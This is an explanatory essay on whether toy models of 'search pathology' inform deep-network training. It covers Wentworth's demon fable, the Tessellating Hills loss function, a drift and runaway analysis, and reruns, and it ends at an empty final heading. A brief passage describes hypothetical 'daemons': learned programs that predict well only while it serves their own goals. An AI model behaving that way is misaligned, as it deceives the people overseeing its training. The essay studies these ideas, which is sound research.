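# Are Toy Models of Search Pathology Informative about Deep Neural Network Training?

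## What is a search pathology?

A search pathology is a self-reinforcing pattern that diverts an optimisation process from its objective. An optimisation process, loosely defined, is anything that repeatedly changes a system in ways that improve some measure. Examples include natural selection, a company seeking profit, and the procedure that trains a neural network. In 2020, an invented mathematical function called Tessellating Hills, which fits on one line, trapped a standard training procedure in such a pattern. People have since disagreed about whether anything similar happens in deep networks, the many-layered networks behind modern AI.

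### Loss, gradient descent and feedback

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Each setting of the parameters gives one value of the loss. With only two parameters, one can draw this as a surface, called the loss landscape, where the parameters give a position on the map and the loss is the height of the ground there. Researchers also talk about the hills and valleys of this landscape for networks with billions of parameters, although nobody can picture it.

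Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. At each step, it computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and moves every parameter a short way against its slope. A setting called the learning rate controls how far. Boston University's *NN I* course notes compare this to being lost in foggy mountains and looking for a valley when you can see only the nearby ground.

A small example from a textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, has two parameters and the loss

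L(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁² + 2x₂².

The lowest point is (0, 0), where the loss is zero. Suppose gradient descent starts at (−5, −2), where the loss is 10.5. The slopes there are 0.2 × (−5) = −1 and 4 × (−2) = −8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step raises x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.8. This moves it to (−4.9, −1.2) and halves the loss to about 5.3. The step went almost entirely in the x₂ direction, although the minimum lay mostly in the x₁ direction. After ten steps x₂ is practically zero, but x₁ has only reached about −4.1. It takes 228 steps to bring both coordinates within 1 per cent of their starting distances from zero. Gradient descent is working correctly here, but the steepest way down from a point does not generally lead straight to the minimum.

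Sometimes the procedure never gets there. The same chapter has a one-parameter loss, x·cos(0.15πx), with a shallow dip near x = −1.83 (loss about −1.2) and a much deeper one near x = 7.27 (loss about −7). Gradient descent from x = 0 moves left into the shallow dip and stays there. It misses the deeper dip because a hill about 1.2 high stands in the way, and the slope at x = 0 gives no information about what lies beyond that hill. The shallow dip is a local minimum, meaning that the loss there is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest overall.

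Real training is also noisy. The loss is an average over all the training examples, and computing its slope exactly means going through every one of them, so each step instead estimates the slope from examples drawn at random. These estimates are right on average, but each one is somewhat off. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* simulates this by adding random numbers to the gradient of a simple bowl whose minimum is at (0, 0). After 50 steps, one run was at about (0.23, −0.08) and another at about (−0.47, 0.11), and more steps of the same size would not have helped. Noise makes the result less precise, but it can also carry the parameters over a low hill that would have stopped a noiseless run.

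The last ingredient is positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change of the same kind. Penn State's *Types of Feedbacks and Their Effects* gives the example of a bank account, where more money earns more interest, which adds more money. "Positive" refers only to the direction of the effect, not to whether it is desirable.

Such loops can be harmless in gradient descent. For example, the loss x² − y² curves upwards along x and downwards along y, like a saddle. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows past 1 on the 26th step. The further the parameters have moved along y, the faster they move and the faster the loss falls. Because this loop's growth lowers the loss, it is not a search pathology, which requires a loop whose growth works against the objective.

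### Wentworth's ball

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described how a search pathology might arise in a short fable, *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020). A ball rolls down a hill in a high-dimensional space, as gradient descent does. Off to one side is a steep drop, hidden behind a small bump. The ball's motion is noisy enough to carry it over the bump eventually, but the bump grows taller as the ball rolls alongside it, until crossing becomes hopeless. The path narrows, twists and flattens, and the ball ends up creeping down a very slight slope between high walls, with far lower ground all around. Wentworth calls the thing that holds the ball a demon.

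The walls form through a kind of selection. At first they are only bumps that happen to run alongside the ball's path for a while. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions. The bump that steers it more effectively stays beside it, and the ball leaves the other behind. After many such encounters, the ball tends to have tall walls beside it, which also lead it away from competing walls. The slow descent contributes too, because it leaves height available for a sharp drop when a competing wall comes near.

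Wentworth extracts a pattern with four parts:

1. There is an optimisation process.
2. Its search is imperfect. Gradient descent, for instance, works from local information only.
3. Something exploits the imperfection, as the high walls do by keeping the ball from the drop.
4. In a rich enough space a feedback loop appears that makes the exploitation more and more effective, and this amounts to a new optimisation process with different goals.

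He then gives three cases from outside machine learning. The most persuasive is the origin of life. A chemical system drifts towards states of lower free energy (roughly, energy available to do work) through small random changes, and energy barriers separate many of these states from one another. Some molecules happened to raise or lower those barriers in a way that produced more of the same molecules, and this feedback loop led to life. Living things maintain stores of free energy that the original process would have run down.

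In the genetic case, the optimiser is natural selection acting on whole organisms, and it is imperfect because it works from random samples. Some gene variants bias this sampling in their own favour. Wentworth says a variant that causes more male offspring can skew a population's sex ratio until the species dies out. One commenter objected that selection should favour daughters as males become common, since daughters then leave more descendants, but later found that the skew can still grow if the gene is on the Y chromosome. Fathers pass the Y chromosome only to sons, so a father whose Y chromosome makes all his offspring male passes it to every one of them, and these sons are no worse at finding mates than other males.

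The third case is a company that is meant to maximise profit but chooses its actions by what appeals to managers, who have their own incentives and limited knowledge. Some actions that make managers look good, such as changing how the company evaluates people, also weaken the link between looking good and making money. This makes the next such action easier to get approved.

These cases are uneven evidence about training. They show that such loops arise in more than one kind of system, but molecules and genes copy themselves and managers have intentions, while a training run is a single point moving over a surface. One commenter similarly noted that the fable has no mechanism for the walls to maintain themselves by drawing work from the ball, as a living cell draws on its surroundings. Another pointed out that an algorithm can return to a saved checkpoint or restart from a random position,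 so a demon can at worst waste the algorithm's time, whereas a physical system can lose resources permanently. This does limit the damage, but only if somebody notices the problem.

A simpler complaint came from a commenter who asked what makes the bumps in the fable grow, and why demons should be weak at first and stronger further in. Wentworth reworked the passage but admitted that he had no good mathematical description of how demons arise. If the loss function is fixed, the landscape can't change, so a bump can "grow" only in the sense that the ball is moving towards places where the bump is higher. The fable therefore needs a quite specific landscape, in which a ridge turns the ball in the same direction that the ridge gets taller.

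### Is a demon just a local minimum?

Several readers suspected that this was a new name for something familiar. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest that covered the post in March 2020, argued that small differences in starting position lead gradient descent to different local minima, and that the most runs end in the minima with the largest catchment areas, which could also be called selection. Another commenter, under the original post, asked what separates these twisting walls from a plain crater.

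Wentworth conceded that the shapes themselves don't differ in any important way, and said the difference is in how the ball gets there. Bumps that run in different directions compete, since the ball will end up following at most one of them. The commenter who had raised the question then explained that a search prone to local minima falls into the first pit it meets, or the first one that is big enough. The search in the fable moves from ridge to ridge, and systematically ends up with the ridges that steer best.

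Competition alone is not enough, however. A pencil balanced on its point can fall in any direction, and each fall reinforces itself and rules out the others, but once the pencil lies on the table nothing more happens. Selection can build something up only if there are many contests and success in one predicts success in the next. Wentworth's other condition, that the hills stay correlated over long distances, makes that prediction possible. A bump that has steered the ball effectively then tends to keep doing so, whereas on a noisy surface the ground a little further on is unrelated to the ground here, so earlier success doesn't carry over. Wentworth thought that noisy landscapes would not produce demons.

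Search pathologies can be hard to distinguish from ordinary local minima in practice, as an example from the comments shows. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, invented and tested its own rules of thumb. One rule inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful rules, so EURISKO used it more often. This feedback loop exploited a weakness in the search. Yet the commenter who raised the example later bet that no other rule would ever have displaced this one, and concluded that it was a "mere" local minimum after all. It still fits the broader definition of a search pathology, because the pattern reinforced itself and diverted the search. A crater that traps a ball doesn't fit that definition, because the ball rolling in doesn't make the crater deeper.

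One reader mentioned simulated annealing, a standard remedy for getting stuck that accepts some uphill moves at random, and fewer over time. Wentworth expected any imperfect optimiser to have the problem, including this one, and remarked that the chemical case is more or less the physical system on which annealing is modelled. He expected the demons to differ between optimisers, depending on what information each uses. That seems right, but it is an argument only that no method is immune, and it leaves open how often any of them would run into trouble.

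### Does the pattern have to be an optimiser?

The most direct objection was to the fourth part of the pattern, where the loop becomes a new optimisation process. One commenter wrote that a self-reinforcing loop is not the same as an optimiser, so an account of demons would have to show them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. The word "demon" suggests this reading because the earlier post *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* used "daemon" for a goal-directed program that turns up in a search for good predictors. Such a program predicts well while that suits its goals, but may stop under other conditions.

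Elsewhere in the same discussion, Wentworth was agnostic about whether demons are intelligent. He replied that the process that produces the demons matters, not the demons themselves. In the chemical case, that process is evolution, which he called a secondary optimiser. Its products are the cells and enzymes, some of which may be clever and others not. He found it alarming that the secondary process works consistently against the original one, as though the two were playing a game in which one side hides information from the other.

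The reply addresses the demand for deliberate choice, since evolution makes no deliberate choices and still produces things that exploit chemistry very well. It does less to address the commenter's other point, that the pattern may be only a feedback loop. If real selection is at work, the patterns should get better at holding the search over time, perhaps even against the remedies people try. A simple feedback loop could still ruin a training run, but it would just grow until something stopped it, without getting better at holding the search.

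Asya Bergal, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished demons from another worry that was much discussed at the time. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had considered training that produces a network which itself optimises, possibly for the wrong goal. This can happen when a network has to cope with diverse environments, because carrying out its own search may be the best way to do so. In Bergal's account, demons come from self-reinforcing flaws in the search procedure, which can push the search hard in a direction unrelated to its objective. The result may or may not be an optimiser. Demons could therefore appear even in training on a narrow task, where a network would gain nothing by searching.

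A network that optimises for a goal of its own can reach an excellent loss and still behave dangerously later. The ball in the fable, by contrast, has a poor loss because it is stuck high up with lower ground nearby. A demon of that type should therefore appear in the training record as a stalled loss, though a stalled loss also has many ordinary causes.

None of this establishes when to expect a demon. Wentworth took his examples to show that demons occur, and he supposed that they need a fairly rich search space with some structure. He left open whether the instability can be quantified and which measurable properties of a landscape make such loops appear.

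## How does the Tessellating Hills landscape trap gradient descent?

Wentworth's fable had no mathematics behind it, so nobody could check whether a ball on a fixed landscape would behave as described. *Tessellating Hills* (DaemonicSigil, 2020), a post by a pseudonymous forum contributor, supplied a landscape where it does. DaemonicSigil wanted an example with a mechanism simple enough to picture, and so defined a loss function and ran gradient descent on it. For about 2,500 steps, nothing remarkable happens. Then the parameters veer sideways, and by step 4,000 the descent has stopped.

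### The function

The loss is

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σⱼ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x),

where x stands for a list of parameters x₀, x₁, …, xₙ and the sum runs over j = 1 to n. There is no network and no data, so this is a synthetic landscape, a loss function written down by hand.

The first term, −x₀, is the objective. It falls by 1 for every unit that x₀ rises, and this slope goes on forever, so there is no lowest point. The other parameters, x₁ to xₙ, don't affect the objective. We can call them side coordinates, since changing them means moving sideways across the slope.

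Each splotch is a pattern of hills and hollows made by adding five waves together. A single wave has the form

s·sin(K·x) + c·cos(K·x).

K, the wavevector, is a list of whole numbers, one per parameter, and K·x is short for k₀x₀ + k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ. The further a number is from zero, the closer together the ridges lie in that parameter's direction, and a zero means the wave doesn't vary in that direction. The code picks each number at random from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and draws s and c from a bell curve centred on zero. Because the numbers in K are whole, the pattern repeats exactly every 2π in each parameter's direction, like floor tiles.

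The key term is the factor xⱼ that multiplies each splotch. In splotch 7, for example, it makes the height of the hills proportional to x₇. The constant ε is small, so the height changes little from one tile to the next, but these changes add up. After ten tiles in the x₇ direction, splotch 7 is a larger part of the landscape. If x₇ is negative, the hills and hollows swap places, but both still grow with distance from zero.

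DaemonicSigil expected this to allow a feedback loop. A ridge at an angle to the ball's path can divert some of its forward motion into a side coordinate. If the ridges of splotch 7 happen to divert the ball towards larger x₇, they become taller and divert it more.

When all the side coordinates are zero, the hills have no height and the loss is exactly −x₀. The loss therefore falls smoothly and without limit along a straight path from the starting point, so if gradient descent gets stuck, the cause isn't the lack of a downhill path.

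### The run

The published run had 16 side coordinates, which makes 17 parameters and 80 waves. It used an ε of 0.0025 and started every parameter at zero. The program took 5,000 steps with a single random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices).

The program moves a distance of 0.2 downhill at each step, however steep the slope is, whereas ordinary gradient descent usually takes longer steps on steeper slopes. It then adds a random displacement in all 17 directions, which is also about 0.2 long in total. Each step is therefore roughly half downhill movement and half noise, but over many steps the downhill movement adds up and most of the noise cancels.

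DaemonicSigil divides the run into three phases. Up to about step 2,500, x₀ rises steadily while the side coordinates wander more or less at random. Between steps 2,500 and 4,000, a "self-reinforcing combination of splotches" takes over and the side coordinates grow drastically, though the growth slows after step 3,500. From step 4,000 the ball sits in a local valley, probably indefinitely.

The post has no chart of the loss, but its author pointed out that the chart of x₀, turned upside down, is a good substitute because the hills contribute little to the total. The loss would therefore fall steadily and then level off. Someone who saw only that curve might well conclude that training had finished.

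One reader couldn't see why x₀ should ever stop rising, since the slope of −x₀ is the same everywhere. Writing out the slopes answers this. Along x₀ the slope is

∂L/∂x₀ = −1 + ε Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂splotchⱼ/∂x₀,

and along a side coordinate xᵢ it is

∂L/∂xᵢ = ε · splotchᵢ(x) + ε Σⱼ xⱼ · ∂splotchⱼ/∂xᵢ.

The −1 in the first equation is a constant push forward on the ball. The sum after it comes from the hills. It appears because each splotch depends on all the parameters, including x₀, as a reply in the comments explained. Where a hill rises steeply enough in the forward direction, the sum cancels the −1.

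The second equation contains the loop, in which larger side coordinates make the hills taller, and taller hills push harder on the side coordinates. This push comes from the equation's second term, which is the sideways slope of all the hills and is proportional to the side coordinates. The first term is only about 0.006 in size, and the second is usually larger after about a dozen steps.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a slanted ridge pushes the ball to one side on the way up and to the other side on the way down. If the two pushes cancelled, taller hills would only make the ball wobble more.

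### Why the two pushes don't cancel

The post doesn't work this out, so what follows is a separate hand calculation, with rough estimates of size. It starts with a single wave of fixed height A, no noise and very small steps:

L = −x₀ + A·sin(K·x).

Let k stand for the side part of the wavevector, so that K = (k₀, k), and let |K|² be the sum of the squares of all its numbers. Let θ = K·x, which gives the ball's position on the wave. When the ball moves against the slope, the equations of motion are

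dx₀/dt = 1 − A·k₀·cos θ,

dx/dt = −A·k·cos θ for the side coordinates,

dθ/dt = k₀ − A·|K|²·cos θ.

The sideways push is proportional to cos θ, which averages to zero over a full wave, so it would cancel if the ball crossed the wave at constant speed. But by the third equation, the ball crosses more slowly wherever cos θ has the same sign as k₀, which is where the ridge rises ahead of it. The ball therefore spends more time on the near side of each ridge than on the far side, so the near side's push lasts longer.

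For small A, this lingering moves the average of cos θ over time from zero to A|K|²/(2k₀). Multiplying by −A·k gives the average sideways velocity:

drift ≈ −A²·|K|²·k / (2k₀).

The sideways drift grows with the square of the ridge height A, because a taller ridge both pushes the ball harder and slows it for longer. For example, with one side coordinate, K = (1, −1) and A = 0.1, the ball drifts one unit sideways for every 100 units forward. Doubling A to 0.2 quadruples the drift.

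The formula fails for the roughly one in five waves with k₀ = 0. Their ridges run parallel to the x₀ direction, so the ball doesn't cross them by moving forward alone.

Physicists know this effect from experiments with microscopic particles. In *An analytical approach to sorting in periodic potentials*, Gleeson, Sancho and colleagues derived a general approximation for the average velocity of a particle dragged across a patterned surface. For one wave without noise, it reduces to the drift above. They wanted to use the effect to sort particles, which is possible because particles that respond differently to the bumps leave the surface at different angles.

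Bernate and Drazer (2011), in *Stochastic and Deterministic Vector Chromatography of Suspended Particles in 1D-Periodic Potentials*, tested the idea with silica and polystyrene beads a few micrometres across. Gravity pulled the beads down a tilted glass surface, at 45 degrees to parallel grooves 65 nanometres deep. The grooves slow only the motion across them, so the beads' path bends towards the direction of the grooves. The measured angles agreed well with the theory, so the sideways push in Tessellating Hills is not a quirk of the code. However, these grooves have a fixed depth, and the beads drift at a steady angle without any runaway.

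Noise has little effect on the steering. In Gleeson and colleagues' approximation, it multiplies the drift from one wave by k₀²/(k₀² + T²|K|⁴), where T measures the strength of the noise. For the published settings, T is about 0.006 and |K|² is typically 34, so noise reduces the drift by about 4 per cent when k₀ is ±1 and by 1 per cent when it is ±2. Noise probably matters more at the start, because it moves the side coordinates away from zero, where the hills have no height.

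They also found that the average deflection is zero on a random surface with no preferred direction, but a single run on Tessellating Hills can still drift. A wave there is as likely to push left as right, so the drift averages out over many random versions of the landscape, but a run takes place on only one version. Each splotch has just five waves, whose pushes almost never cancel exactly, and because the pattern repeats, the remaining push has the same direction in every tile. If the surface never repeated, the ball would keep meeting new ridges, and most of their pushes would cancel. This fits the suggestion under *Demons in Imperfect Search* that demons need hills where the steering in one place predicts the steering further on.

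### From drift to runaway

The next step is to let the height depend on the ball's position. In splotch j, a wave has height A = ε·R·xⱼ, where R² = s² + c², which averages 2. Since the drift is proportional to A², the hills of splotch j move their own coordinate at a rate proportional to xⱼ²:

dxⱼ/dt ≈ g·xⱼ².

Here g is a fixed number that comes from adding −ε²R²|K|²kⱼ/(2k₀) over the splotch's waves. If xⱼ starts at X, the solution is

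xⱼ(t) = X / (1 − g·X·t).

This is faster than exponential growth, which doubles at equal intervals. Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(g·X). A real run can't do that, because its steps have a limited length and the approximation fails once the hills are tall. But the formula does explain why the published run has a long quiet stretch and then a sudden departure.

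Because xⱼ² is positive on both sides of zero, the push on xⱼ always points the same way. If g is positive, a positive xⱼ grows. A negative xⱼ moves towards zero, more and more slowly, until noise carries it across, and then it grows too. The landscape therefore tends to push each coordinate to the side where it runs away. The random wandering of the first phase affects when the runaway happens more than whether it happens.

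Small leads also grow into large ones. If two coordinates have the same g, with one at 2 and the other at 3, the first has only reached 6 by the time the second reaches infinity under the formula. If their values of g differ, the coordinate with the largest g·X reaches infinity first. This product combines how well the coordinate's hills steer with how far chance has already moved it.

In the full function, the hills of each splotch push on all 16 side coordinates, not only their own, so the runaway growth is usually in a mix of coordinates. If the drift a mix produces has the same proportions as the mix itself, the mix grows without changing direction, at a rate proportional to the square of its size. This would explain why the post describes a combination of splotches.

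This process should take thousands of steps. Each step adds a random amount of about 0.2/√17 ≈ 0.049 to every coordinate. These random amounts mostly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after 2,500 steps noise alone has moved each coordinate by about 0.049 × 50 ≈ 2.4. A typical size for g, allowing for the waves' random signs, is about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Starting from 2.4, the runaway time 1/(g·X) is then about 600 units. Early in the run, the ball covers one unit in five steps, so 600 units take about 3,000 steps.

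That estimate is for one typical splotch on its own. The best-steering splotch of the 16 should be faster, perhaps by a factor of two, and pushes from other splotches can speed it up further. In the published run, the second phase took about 1,500 steps. The estimate, which was not adjusted to fit that number, is too rough to predict it but has the right order of magnitude.

### From steering to stopping

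A ball that drifts sideways is still going downhill. In the simplest case, a ridge straight across its path can stop it. Juniper, Straube and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Colloidal particles driven across periodic optical potential energy landscapes*, using plastic beads pulled along a row of wells made by laser light. In theory, if a constant force F drives a bead across a sine-shaped landscape that opposes it with a force of at most F_C, the bead stays locked in one well unless F is larger than F_C. When F is larger, the bead slides over every ridge at an average speed proportional to √(F² − F_C²).

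In Tessellating Hills the drive is 1. A head-on wave whose steepest slope is 0.5 would lower the average speed to 0.87. A slope of 0.9 would lower it to 0.44, and a slope of 1 would stop the motion. The small-height approximation gives 0.60 at a slope of 0.9, so it badly understates how sharply the speed drops near the threshold. Juniper and colleagues found that the exact formula described their beads well when the wells were close together, but wells further apart needed a model with a different shape. They also found that random jostling matters near the threshold but hardly at all when the drive is strong.

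A slanted ridge, by contrast, can capture a particle and redirect it without stopping it. Bernate and Drazer explain that below the threshold, a particle without noise can't cross the ridges but can still slide along them.

This sort of capture takes little height. In Tessellating Hills, a wave captures the ball when A·|K|² reaches the size of k₀. A head-on wave with k₀ = 1 would need a height of 1, but a typical slanted wave with k₀ = 1 and |K|² = 34 needs only about 0.03, which it has once its coordinate reaches about 8. The slanted wave's ridges run almost parallel to the ball's path, so holding the ball takes little force and slows it only slightly, to 97 per cent of its original forward speed.

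A single wave of this kind therefore steers the ball but barely slows it, so stopping the ball takes many waves. Each ridge that holds the ball removes one direction in which it could still move. There are 17 directions in all, so 17 ridges with independent orientations are enough to hold it completely, and the function has 80 waves. This picture is simplified, since the waves overlap and the ball's motion depends only on their sum, but it suggests why the ball first goes off course and only later stops.

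Comparing slopes shows roughly where that happens. If |x| is the ball's sideways distance from the smooth road, measured across all 16 side coordinates, the slope of the hills along x₀ at a typical point is about 3.2·ε·|x|. After 2,500 steps, noise alone would have brought the ball to |x| ≈ 10, where this slope is only 0.08. The main slope is much larger, at 1, which is consistent with the steady rise of x₀ in the first phase.

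On average, the hills are as steep as the main slope when |x| is about 126, but the steepest places reach that level sooner. At half that distance, the hills cancel or outweigh the main slope in about one place in forty. When the sideways slopes are included, the typical slope of the hills across all 17 directions together reaches 1 at |x| ≈ 31. The ball should therefore get stuck somewhere between a few tens of units and a little over a hundred. It could travel about 300 units in the 1,500 steps of the second phase, which is more than enough to get that far.

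The reader who had asked about the slope of x₀ suspected that the fixed step length was to blame, because a ball in a pit might circle the centre, with only a small part of each step going into x₀. DaemonicSigil saw no regular oscillation in the charts and attributed the wobbles in the last phase to the added noise. The suspicion is also doubtful because, leaving aside noise and overshooting, step length changes how fast the ball follows its path downhill but not the path itself, so ordinary steps would lead into the same pit. Once the ball is there, the fixed length keeps it hopping around the bottom, since its steps don't shrink as the ground levels out.

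The run didn't use regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values. Such a penalty would eventually have stopped x₀ from rising even without any hills, which would have made the stall uninteresting.

### What was built in and what emerged

Much of this behaviour follows directly from choices in the formula. The factor xⱼ makes the hills grow with distance. The whole-number wavevectors make the pattern repeat, so small pushes add up. Because those numbers are random, almost every ridge lies at an angle to the path. The main slope stays at 1 while the hills keep growing, so the hills must dominate at a large enough distance. With these choices, a runaway looks close to unavoidable if gradient descent runs for long enough.

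The code doesn't specify which combination of splotches will dominate, which direction the ball will go, or that it will leave the road after about 2,500 steps. These follow from the random waves and the noise. It also isn't obvious from the formula that fixed hills will push the ball consistently to one side, since that depends on the ball spending more time on the near side of each ridge.

The example does supply the specific landscape that the fable needed. Its hills steer the ball towards places where the hills are taller, and this takes no intelligence or copying.

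Tessellating Hills gives less support to the idea that such a loop becomes an optimiser itself. Each splotch's steering ability, the number g, does not change during the run, so the winning hills grow taller without getting better at steering. This is selection in the sense that some combinations win and others lose, but it lacks the gradual improvement seen in evolution. Readers soon reran the code with other settings to test whether even this weaker kind of selection occurred.

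Reactions to the post were mostly positive. One commenter twice thought they had found a flaw in the function as a model of demons, but both times saw that the definition avoided it. Another described the loop correctly and asked why a natural search problem would have the same property. The two possibilities they could think of were that the patterns might be intelligent enough to detect which direction would strengthen them, or that a pattern might push in that direction by chance. Tessellating Hills is an example of the second, but the commenter called it "rigged a bit" because the strengthening was part of the design.

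DaemonicSigil agreed that this was "a pretty contrived model", did not know how common demons are in real life, and wrote that the model "doesn't really shed much light on that question". DaemonicSigil was interested in seeing a demon form at all, in a situation simple enough for a person to understand everything that happens. The concession seems right, and the calculation above makes it more specific. For the same loop to arise in training a network, moving in some direction would have to strengthen the features of the landscape that push the parameters in that direction, and keep doing so over a long distance. In Tessellating Hills, the factor xⱼ and the repeating tiles guarantee both.

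## Does the trap survive changes to the model?

If the trap appeared only at one choice of settings, it would be weak evidence even about other invented landscapes. Readers of the post reran its code with fewer dimensions and later with many more. The trap reappeared with a single side coordinate. The result with 1,000 side coordinates was ambiguous, though people have since cited it as a sign that such traps fade in larger spaces. Both reruns also made the hills much steeper, apparently by accident.

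### One side coordinate

The ball still got stuck when a commenter under *Tessellating Hills* cut the 16 side coordinates to one so that a 3D plot could show the whole landscape.

With one side coordinate there is only one splotch, so a trap doesn't need competition between splotches. This counts against the idea that demons arise by selection.

The commenter also raised ε from 0.0025 to 0.10, and this may matter more than the number of dimensions. By a hand calculation, the hills' slope along x₀ then matches the main slope once x₁ is about 3 units from zero. Noise alone would typically carry x₁ that far in about 500 steps. In the original run, noise alone would have left the hills' slope at about a tenth of the main slope after the full 5,000 steps, so something else had to push the ball outwards. In the one-dimensional version, the ball could have wandered into tall hills by chance, without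 any feedback loop.

### The dispute over seed 1725

In *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, DaemonicSigil initially worried that the model didn't rely on selection effects, but then tried a few other random seeds in the one-dimensional version and was reassured that some, such as 1725, produced no trap. Presumably, DaemonicSigil reasoned that a trap forms only if the landscape happens to contain a pattern that steers well.

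The commenter, FactorialCode, was not convinced. In seed 1725 the ridges were exactly orthogonal (at right angles) to x₀, a coincidence that should become very rare with more dimensions. A longer run of the same seed also slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. FactorialCode suggested that the ball may simply get stuck on the first non-orthogonal ridge it meets, without any serious selection.

FactorialCode is right that one trap-free seed can't establish selection. That seed shows that the trap depends on how the ridges are arranged, which both sides would expect. The explanation that the ridges line up exactly is less convincing, because all five waves must then have a zero in the same place. This happens in about 1 landscape in 3,125, yet DaemonicSigil had found more than one trap-free seed among just a few.

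The direction of the ridges also matters. Ridges straight across the path can block the ball, though they can't steer it, and with ε at 0.10 they would usually block it well within 5,000 steps. A run without a trap fits better with ridges parallel to the path, which can't block the ball. The late slowdown could then come from the fixed step length, because more of each step goes sideways instead of forward as the ball wanders onto steeper side slopes. Printing the five wavevectors would show which way the ridges ran.

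Snagging and selection are also hard to tell apart in one dimension. A ball that snags on a slanted ridge slides along it. The ridge gets taller and holds the ball more firmly if the slide takes x₁ away from zero, but shrinks and releases the ball if the slide takes x₁ towards zero. The ball therefore tends to end up on ridges that take x₁ away from zero, which is a crude form of selection even with only one splotch.

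Snagging is a less likely explanation of the published run. A single slanted ridge barely slows the ball there, and the side coordinates grew for about 1,500 steps before everything stopped. That looks more like a gradual buildup than a ball catching on the first obstacle.

A better test would keep all 16 side coordinates and repeat the run a hundred times on the same landscape with different noise. This would require separate seeds for the landscape and the noise, which the code currently sets with a single seed. One can predict from the wavevectors which combinations of splotches should steer best. If selection is at work, those combinations should win in most of the hundred runs. If the ball just snags, the winning combinations should vary with the noise and steer no better than the others.

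A second experiment could make all the hills grow at the same rate over time, wherever the ball goes, so that no pattern could strengthen itself by steering the ball. If the ball still veered off and stopped in much the same way, tall hills would be enough to explain the trap. Neither side of the exchange reported such a test.

### A thousand side coordinates

Another reader asked whether the ball would still get stuck in, say, 10,000 dimensions, since having more directions to escape makes it harder to get stuck in a local minimum. The reader also asked how the number of dimensions affects the time before the ball gets stuck.

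About two and a half years after the original post, Ulisse Mini ran the code with 1,000 side coordinates and 10,000 steps. Mini wrote that the run "appears to be on the way to" a minimum, but was unsure whether the other settings should also have changed at this scale.

Later accounts of the rerun were less cautious. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2023 that it had produced very different results, and that this weakly suggested that more dimensions reduce demon formation. In a later forum discussion, *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, a commenter said that in this more realistic case the phenomenon "went away, or was going away", but Mini had reported neither. A run that is still moving toward a minimum may just be a slower version of the original.

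Mini was right to doubt the settings. The squares of the numbers in a wavevector average 2, so its typical length is √(2(n + 1)), where n is the number of side coordinates. This is about 5.8 for n = 16 and 45 for n = 1,000. The ridges are closer together when the wavevector is longer, so ridges of the same height are steeper.

The table gives estimates of how steep the hills would have become by the end of each run if only noise had moved the ball sideways. Each estimate is a typical slope for all directions combined, and the main slope is 1.

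| Run | ε | Steps | Wavevector length | Sideways distance from noise | Hill slope there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 side coordinate | 0.10 | 5,000 | 2 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 16 (published run) | 0.0025 | 5,000 | 5.8 | 14 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 (Mini) | 0.0025 | 10,000 | 45 | 20 | 5.0 |

So both reruns put the ball among hills roughly ten times as steep as those noise alone would have carried it to in the original. In Mini's version, the hills become as steep as the main slope after only about 400 steps, so the long phase in which they hardly matter almost disappears.

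Almost all of that extra steepness is sideways. Along x₀, the hills' slope would be only about 0.16 at the end of Mini's run, far too little to cancel the main slope in most places. But each step always moves the ball 0.2 downhill, and where the sideways slope is 5, only about 0.04 of that is forward. x₀ would therefore rise at a fifth of its original rate even if nothing were trapping the ball. If a chart shows x₀ rising more slowly in this landscape, the ball could be trapped or just moving mostly sideways.

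A fairer comparison would keep the wavevectors at their original length. For example, each wave could vary along x₀, the coordinate of its own splotch, and 15 other coordinates picked at random, and stay constant along the rest. The hills would then be as steep at a given distance as in the published run, regardless of the number of side coordinates.

In that version, Pope's suggestion may well be right. The same total amount of noise is spread over more coordinates, so with 1,000 of them, each drifts only about an eighth as far in the same time. Since a splotch's steering grows with the square of its coordinate, the runaway should take several times longer to begin. But this estimate treats each splotch separately, and 1,000 splotches have many more ways to combine. It also predicts that a demon would still form, only later.

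### The step rule and the noise

Neither rerun changed how the ball moves, although this was also a choice. Mini thought that other optimisers would be interesting to try.

Replacing the fixed step with ordinary gradient descent would make little difference at first, because the main slope is 1 and a learning rate of 0.2 gives the same step of 0.2. The change could matter more on very steep hills, where a slope of 5 would give a step of 1, which might carry the ball over several ridges. The step rule could therefore determine whether Mini's landscape has a trap at all.

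Momentum is likely to matter even in the original model. Many training methods use it to carry part of each step into the next. The sideways drift depends on the ball lingering on the near side of each ridge, and momentum makes the ball respond less and later to each ridge. Adding momentum to the earlier calculation for a single low wave, at the common setting of 0.9 and the same forward speed, cuts the drift to about a fifth when k₀ is ±1 and to about a fifteenth when it is ±2.

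The runaway would then start much later, and a run of 5,000 steps might show nothing unusual. This prediction would be easy to check because the model is only a few lines of code. If it holds, the demon depends on the optimiser as well as the landscape, as Wentworth expected of demons in general.

The noise is about as large as the downhill step. People often add noise to help a search escape traps, but here it also helps the ball get into one, because nothing near the starting point pulls the side coordinates back to zero. Doubling the noise would make the side coordinates wander twice as far in the same time. The approximation used earlier suggests that it would also weaken the steering by 14 to 39 per cent, depending on the wave. On balance, the runaway should start sooner.

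The outcome without noise is hard to predict. The side coordinates would still leave zero, because the splotches give them a small push. However, the waves whose ridges run parallel to the path form shallow valleys that could keep a noiseless ball near the path permanently. The published noise is strong enough to carry the ball out of these valleys early in the run. The demon in Tessellating Hills may therefore need noise to form. That would be worth knowing before comparing the model with real training, where the noise comes from the choice of examples and changes as the parameters change.

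### Pope's assessment

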